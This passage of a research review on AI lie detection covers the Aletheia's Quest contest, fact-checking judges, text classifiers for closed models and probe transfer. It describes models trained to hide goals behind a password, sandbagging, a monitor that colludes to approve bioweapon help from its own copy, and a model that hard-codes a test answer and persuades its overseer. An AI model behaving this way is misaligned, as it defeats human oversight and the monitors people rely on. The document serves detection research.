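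Other ways to verify a belief have a similar weakness. To include a lie in a test, researchers must first show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore leaves out lies that researchers can't verify with any available method, and these may also be the hardest for the detector to catch.

### Aletheia's Quest

The lie-detection contest of July 2026 compared many detectors on the same data. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) describes the plan, in which nine teams would create collections of lies and other teams would build detectors. The final ranking would use average AUROC on hidden test data, to reward detectors that work on new lies and new models. During the contest, teams could submit detectors repeatedly and see their scores on two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

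EleutherAI's black-box detector relied on a judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, that was much smaller than the models it judged. For each conversation, the detector took four steps:

1. It hid the final reply and had the judge answer the user's question from its own knowledge.
2. It had the judge rewrite the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, without tone or filler.
3. It asked the judge whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with instructions to count it as deceptive if any claim was stated confidently but false.
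4. It repeated the question with the two options in reverse order, to cancel any preference for the first or second.

The white-box version also showed the judged model its own conversation, as if someone else were being audited, and prompted it to say whether the final reply was accurate and honest. It compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and gave this signal the same weight as the judge's score. A probe on activations affected the score only if the conversation involved software tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. The table gives the average AUROC over three model families.

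| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge (black-box) | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best probe (white-box) | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The organisers' simple judge had nearly solved Iris before the contest began, so most of the improvement was on Notus. The small difference between EleutherAI's two versions is weak evidence about the value of activations, because the white-box version rarely used its probe. EleutherAI had tried more than ten probes, most of which did well on the development data but fell towards chance on the validation sets. It later ran five of them on a wide range of other datasets, and each ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

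The validation scores probably overstate performance on new data, because EleutherAI tested about 290 variants over the month and used its leaderboard results to decide what to try next. On the last day, a rival team, SAIN Groningen, overtook it with a fine-tuned model that scored about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track. Results on the hidden test data should show how much of this performance carries over. The organisers had not announced them when EleutherAI published its account, and they don't appear to be public as of early October 2026.

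### Does checking facts detect lies?

EleutherAI's detector mostly checks whether a reply is true, but a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. In tests, false statements are often also lies because of how researchers choose the questions. For their trivia test, Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Any false answer to such a question contradicts the model's earlier answer, so a perfect fact-checker would match every label.

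In ordinary use, models also make honest mistakes. Suppose 10,000 statements include 100 lies and 900 honest mistakes, and all the lies are false. A perfect fact-checker flags all 1,000 false statements, so it catches every lie, but only 10% of the statements it flags are lies. In the test above, every statement it flagged would have been a lie.

A judge can also use its own knowledge to estimate what another model knows. EleutherAI showed this by asking Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, then selecting 60 that the model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It paired all 120 questions with the same reply, that the assistant didn't know the answer, which is a lie for the first 60 and honest for the rest. Although the reply contains no facts to check, three judges from different model families distinguished the lies from the honest replies with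 AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

The explanation seems to be that models know many of the same things. The label could be predicted with an AUROC of 0.82 from whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly. When one of the two models didn't know an answer, the other didn't either in about 96% of cases, compared with a base rate of about 23%. After EleutherAI accounted for what the judge knew, the judge's ability to separate lies from honest replies was indistinguishable from chance.

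A fact-checking judge can detect lies only by assuming that the judged model believes what the judge believes. This is reasonable for widely known facts, but it fails if training has removed a fact from the judged model or taught it a falsehood, or if the judged model knows more than the judge. The assumption also doesn't help with lies about the model's own conclusions or intentions, because general knowledge doesn't tell a judge whether a model has decided that its user is a woman, or whether it is getting maths questions wrong on purpose. Smith and colleagues similarly object that a monitor which catches a false answer by knowing the right one isn't really a deception detector.

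An AI agent that works on a project for hours can deceive its user without saying anything false, for example by leaving out a failed experiment or giving too much weight to favourable results. EleutherAI encountered such cases while using AI agents for its own research. A belief check can't label them because it needs a definite claim to compare with the model's neutral answer, so a detector trained on its labels would have no examples of this kind of deception.

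## Judging a model whose internals cannot be inspected

Many of the most widely used language models are closed, which means that their developers sell access to the output but don't publish the weights. An outsider who wants to know whether such a model is lying usually has to judge by its text. A short argument suggests that this can't work:

1. The target is an internal state of the model, such as a belief or an intention.
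2. Two models can produce the same text from different internal states.
3. A classifier that reads only the text gives both models the same verdict.
4. So the classifier is wrong about at least one of them.

UK AISI trained models to deny knowing a user's gender. When asked directly, such a model falsely says it has no such information, while an ordinary model gives the same answer honestly. If the two transcripts match word for word, a classifier that sees only the transcript and flags the lie will also flag the honest answer.

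The argument shows that a text classifier can't be perfect, but it doesn't show how good one can be. The best possible classifier gives each text its more common label, as it did with the 75 conversations that looked alike in an earlier example. Its error rate is

Σ over all texts x of min{P(x, lie), P(x, honest)},

so it depends on how often lies and honest answers have the same text. This depends in turn on how well each premise holds.

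### Defining the target as behaviour

A developer can avoid the first premise by choosing a target that can be determined from the transcript alone. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) counts an answer as deceptive if the earlier part of the conversation directly contradicts it. In one of its roughly 65,000 examples, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to underage users. The finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the answer "no" counts as deceptive whatever the model believed. Identical transcripts always get the same label, so the conclusion no longer follows.

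Under this definition, a model that overlooked the log entry counts as deceptive, but a model that avoids the subject by reciting true sales figures does not. This may not matter to a user who only needs to know whether to rely on the answer, but someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour needs to know why it gave that answer. A model that overlooked the entry would probably correct itself when shown it, while one that meant to hide the incident might try another way to hide it.

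The belief-check label is also defined by behaviour, since it compares a model's answer under pressure with its neutral answer. But the neutral answer comes from a different conversation, and two models can give the same answer under pressure and different neutral answers. The argument therefore applies to this label as much as to belief when the classifier reads only the pressured conversation.

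### Traces in other conversations

Two models in different internal states can easily give the same reply, but their replies are much less likely to match in every conversation. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. The model convincingly denied having this goal when a monitor questioned it, unless the questioner gave a password. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) uses this model to illustrate that a secret goal may leave no evidence in a model's output.

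The evidence is in the physics answers, not the denials. If an ordinary model used the word in 1 physics answer in 50, the chance of seeing it in five answers in a row would be about 1 in 300 million. An auditor would still have to think to compare physics answers and then notice the word.

Weaker traces can add up too. Suppose each conversation is 1.2 times as likely to come from a model with a hidden goal as from one without. One conversation is very weak evidence, but 20 independent ones multiply the odds of a hidden goal by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. A classifier that judges each conversation separately can't combine this evidence.

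The traces also have to appear in conversations that the auditor sees, and a random sample can easily miss a rare one.

The second premise is weakest when both transcripts come from the same model. Two identical and complete transcripts from one model involve the same activations, and so presumably the same state. The states can differ only if the transcripts leave something out, such as a confidential system prompt or the model's written reasoning. The argument therefore applies mainly when a classifier is used on a different model, or a different version of the same model, than it was trained on.

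### Asking more questions

An auditor who can talk to the model doesn't have to rely on a single transcript. The belief check and the detector with 50 unrelated questions both ask the model more questions and add its answers to the input. The auditor may also know which model wrote a text. If trusted labels show that one model is usually lying when it writes a certain sentence and another usually isn't, a classifier can judge that sentence differently depending on which model wrote it.

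Questions are less useful if training has taught the model how to answer them. FAR.AI's Deception Team cite two examples. In an auditing game at Anthropic, the team with only black-box access couldn't find a model's hidden misbehaviour. In FAR.AI's own study of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), investigators using black-box methods couldn't identify the models that were doing it. Researchers had planted the behaviour in both exercises, so the results show that questioning can fail but not how often it would fail with an ordinary product.

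A classifier that reads one transcript and has no other information about the model can't reliably detect a belief or intention that leaves no trace in that transcript. More transcripts and more questions reduce the problem, but a belief or intention may still affect the model's behavior only in situations that nobody has tested.

### From an open model to a closed one

Developers who can't get labels for a closed model can try using a probe to label an open model's conversations, training a text classifier on those labels, and running the classifier on the closed model's conversations.

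Even if every label is right, the last step requires that a given text be equally likely to contain a lie whichever model wrote it:

P(lie | text, closed model) = P(lie | text, open model).

This is the first condition for importance weighting, applied to a change of model. The condition fails if, for example, the open model is usually lying when it uses a certain excuse but the closed model is usually honest when it uses the same excuse, and reweighting can't correct that.

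EleutherAI's finding that models tend to know the same things gives some reason to expect the condition to hold for well-known facts. There is less reason to expect it to hold for intentions or a model's knowledge of itself, which probably depend more on how each company trains its models. Testing the condition directly would require trusted labels from the closed model, and the developer is using an open model because there aren't any. Researchers can still measure how similar open and closed models are without access to the closed model's internals.

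### How closely open models match closed ones

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked when researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one. They tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. They had direct access to five models (Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen2.5) and reached the other six through an interface that returns the probabilities of the most likely next words.

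They computed each model's log-odds, ln P(true) − ln P(false), from these probabilities. If a model gives "true" 80% and "false" 20%, the log-odds are 1.39. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. If deleting a sentence lowers "true" to 50%, the log-odds fall to 0, so that sentence contributed 1.39. If deleting another lowers "true" only to 78%, that sentence contributed 0.12. Two models can give the same answer while relying on different sentences.

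The table gives the median r² between pairs of models, where r² is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains.

| What the models agree on | Open and closed pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Effect of deleting each sentence | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Effect of deleting each word | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Models would show some agreement on the effects of deleting sentences even if none of them responded to the sentences' content. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled the effects among sentences with the same role and position, on questions with the same correct answer and the same answers from each model. A median r² of 0.18 remained across all pairs, nearly all of it from deleting the question itself, which moves every model away from its answer. For passage sentences alone, shuffling left 0.02, while the unshuffled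 r² for open and closed pairs was 0.37. Random variation between runs would still allow an r² of at least 0.91, so the similarity is real but far from complete.

Most of the 0.67 reflects agreement on whether the answer is "true" or "false", and very little reflects agreement on how strongly the evidence supports it. When the comparison was limited to questions where the correct answer is "true" and both models get it right, the median r² for open and closed pairs fell to 0.19 for the log-odds and rose to 0.53 for the effects of deleting sentences. The overall results therefore don't show that models agree on the answer but disagree on why. An open model that gives the same answers as a closed one may have very different confidence in them.

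### Attention patterns

The team also compared attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier word when it computes the next one. These weights are visible only with white-box access. Average attention to each sentence was very similar across the five open models (median r² of 0.90), but an open model's attention was almost useless for predicting which sentences drove another model's answer (median r² of 0.002).

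Attention predicted a sentence's effect on the answer poorly, partly because attention is never negative, while a sentence can push an answer either way. It predicted the size of the effect better when direction was ignored, but its r² was still only 0.20, or 0.14 for sentences of the passage. Deleting a sentence requires no access to the model's internals, yet it gives a researcher much more information about what drives the answer. Chlenski and colleagues call this general pattern an access-validity inversion. A developer who found the same attention patterns in five open models could easily, and wrongly, infer that a closed model reaches its answers in the same way.

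### When an open model is a good stand-in

Agreement between the models varied greatly by question. The team ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen2.5-14B's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of cases, compared with 47% for the other questions. Random guessing would have been right 29% of the time in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time. The ranking uses only the open model, so a developer could use it to decide when to trust the comparison.

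The results were worse when the two models gave different answers. For questions in the top third that a closed model got wrong but Qwen got right, the most influential sentence was the same in only 40% to 49% of cases, depending on the closed model. When both gave the same wrong answer, the sentence was the same in 66% to 80% of cases. An open model can help explain a closed model's mistakes only if it makes the same mistakes. The same may be true of lies, and the open model may not tell the lies a developer most wants to find.

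Researchers often produce lies by changing the prompt, so it matters whether a new prompt affects different models in the same way. In another experiment, the team replaced the system prompt with each of ten alternatives and measured how each model's log-odds shifted on 400 harder questions. The mean r² was 0.48 for the log-odds themselves but only 0.09 for the shifts, so a new prompt often affected two models differently. These prompts came from a program designed to improve accuracy, and none was meant to encourage lying. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a prompt that makes an open model lie will have the same effect on a closed one.

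The study has several limits:

- **Models it excluded.** The method requires log-probabilities, so the team had to leave out Claude and GPT-5, whose interfaces don't provide them.
- **Models it counts as closed.** Three of the six are large Llama models with published weights, which the team reached through an interface because it lacked the capacity to run them. They account for half of the 30 open and closed pairs.
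- **Missing values.** The interface returned only the 19 most likely words, so "true" or "false" could be missing when a model was nearly certain of the other. The team left these cases out of its main BoolQ results. Filling them in with an extreme value lowers the 0.40 in the table to 0.17. The team attributes most of this fall to the filled-in values, but leaving the cases out removes those where the closed models were most confident.
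- **Tasks.** Every task had a fixed set of answers. The team didn't test open-ended writing or lying.

The study therefore can't show whether a text classifier trained on an open model's lies would work on a closed model. It does suggest a simple way to choose the open model, by comparing its answers with the closed model's. Across all 55 pairs of models, pairs that agreed more on answers also agreed more on the effects of deleting sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

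### Carrying a probe to a new model

A probe normally works only on the model it was trained on, because two models can store the same information in different coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes a way around this. The developer chooses a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and runs them through both models. Each new text is then described by the angle between its activations u and those of every anchor v:

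angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

Suppose a text has the activations (1, 0) in one model, and two anchors have (0, 1) and (1, 1). The angles between the text and the anchors are 90° and 45°. A second model might store the same information rotated by a quarter turn, with the text at (0, 1) and the anchors at (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). A probe trained on the first model's coordinates would fail on the second, but the angles stay the same, so a probe trained on them could work on both.

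Real models differ by more than a rotation, so the researchers tested whether the angles were similar enough for a probe to transfer between models. They joined the activations from all layers into one list, trained a probe on the angles in one model, and applied it unchanged to another. The table shows the AUROC for each new model, tested with the probe that had transferred best among the other models.

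| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is unsafe (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether an answer is unsafe (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Which of two answers is true (TruthfulQA) | 0.891 | 0.731 |

Averaged over each group of tasks, none of which involved lying, the probes kept between 85% and 99% of their advantage over chance, but some transfers failed completely. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a transferred probe predicted whether maths solutions were correct with an AUROC of 0.52, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached about 0.79. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the transferred probe couldn't detect it. A developer without labels for the new model would have no way to notice this failure.

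This method requires the new model's activations on the anchors and on every text to be judged, so someone who has only a closed model's text can't use it. But an outside group could train a probe on an open model and send it, with the anchors, to the company that owns the closed model. The company could run the probe without handing over weights or labelling any data, though the outside group would have to trust the company to report the scores accurately.

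### Access and validity

FAR.AI's Deception Team arg
ues that white-box methods deserve much more attention. A model could reflexively answer "no" when asked whether it is misaligned. But the team thinks deceiving only when it is unlikely to be caught probably requires the model to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. A probe might detect these representations even when the model's text shows no sign of deception.

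FAR.AI also argues that a linear probe avoids two problems with using a language model as the monitor, because a probe can't collude or be persuaded. The first problem is that the monitor may not be trustworthy. FAR.AI built a model that judges safety accurately on almost all transcripts but always approves those in which a copy of itself helps with bioweapons, even though nothing in them identifies the model that wrote them. The second problem is that the monitor may be too weak. Another FAR.AI model solved a programming problem by hard-coding the expected answer to the one test it was shown. It then persuaded a small Llama model to accept the solution, even though the Llama model had instructions to look for that trick. FAR.AI built both models to show that these failures are possible, so the models aren't evidence of how common the failures are.

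A probe may also pick out the wrong representation and fail on new data. It may generalise less well than a text monitor, which starts with a language model's broad knowledge. The lie detection results in the previous section support this concern.

White-box access gives the classifier richer input, but the labels can still measure the wrong thing. In Li and colleagues' comparison of hallucination detectors, GPT-4o-mini labeled each response by checking it against reference answers. Detectors that read activations and those that read only text were therefore both scored on whether the answer was right. A high score for a white-box detector in that test isn't evidence that it can detect what a model believes.

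To support a claim about belief, a developer has to show that the measure changes when the belief should change and otherwise stays the same. With white-box access, the developer can run more of these tests, such as pushing the model's activations in a direction that a probe has found. But Heidari and colleagues showed that a direction can influence behaviour and still be a poor measure.

Training the judged model on a detector's verdicts can also change what those verdicts mean, because the model may become more honest or learn to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave observed both outcomes.

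### What outside evaluators can see

Until autumn 2026, outside researchers mostly tested AI companies' models for a limited time before release. In September, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

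Anthropic has since given this access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Accenture as Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will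 pay for Accenture's work.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, so an assessor who can run one with suitable tools can compute the model's activations.

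- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about whether models try to subvert their developers' control, including whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.
- **Goodfire** will analyse model internals during training. The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings.
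- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (both statements are in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look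 independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If it does, Apollo Research can publicly explain how this limits its conclusions.

An evaluator embedded at the company with access to checkpoints could test a text classifier directly on a closed model, which other outsiders can't do. They could run belief checks and probes on the model, have people review a random sample of conversations, and publish the classifier's error rates. Customers who see only the text could then use those rates, at least until the company released a new version.

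Someone still has to read the conversations. When researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, they had too much material to read in their six days on site. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

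The table lists claims that someone might make about a closed model, and the evidence that each requires.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The answer is false | A reliable source for the facts |
| The answer contradicts information the model was given | The complete conversation, including the system prompt |
| The answer contradicts what the model says without pressure | Repeated neutral questions to the same version of the model |
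| The classifier's error rate on this model is low | Trusted labels for a random sample of this model's own conversations |
| A closed model relies on the same evidence as an open one | The effect of deleting the same passages from both models' prompts, on the kind of task in question |
| The model believed the opposite of what it said | Evidence of its belief during the conversation itself, from written reasoning or from a probe validated on this model |
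| The model intended to deceive | Experiments that change what it could gain by deceiving, or whether it would be caught, and check whether its behaviour changes to match |
| The model has no hidden goal | More than any current method can provide; tests cover only the situations they include, and probes only the representations they can read |
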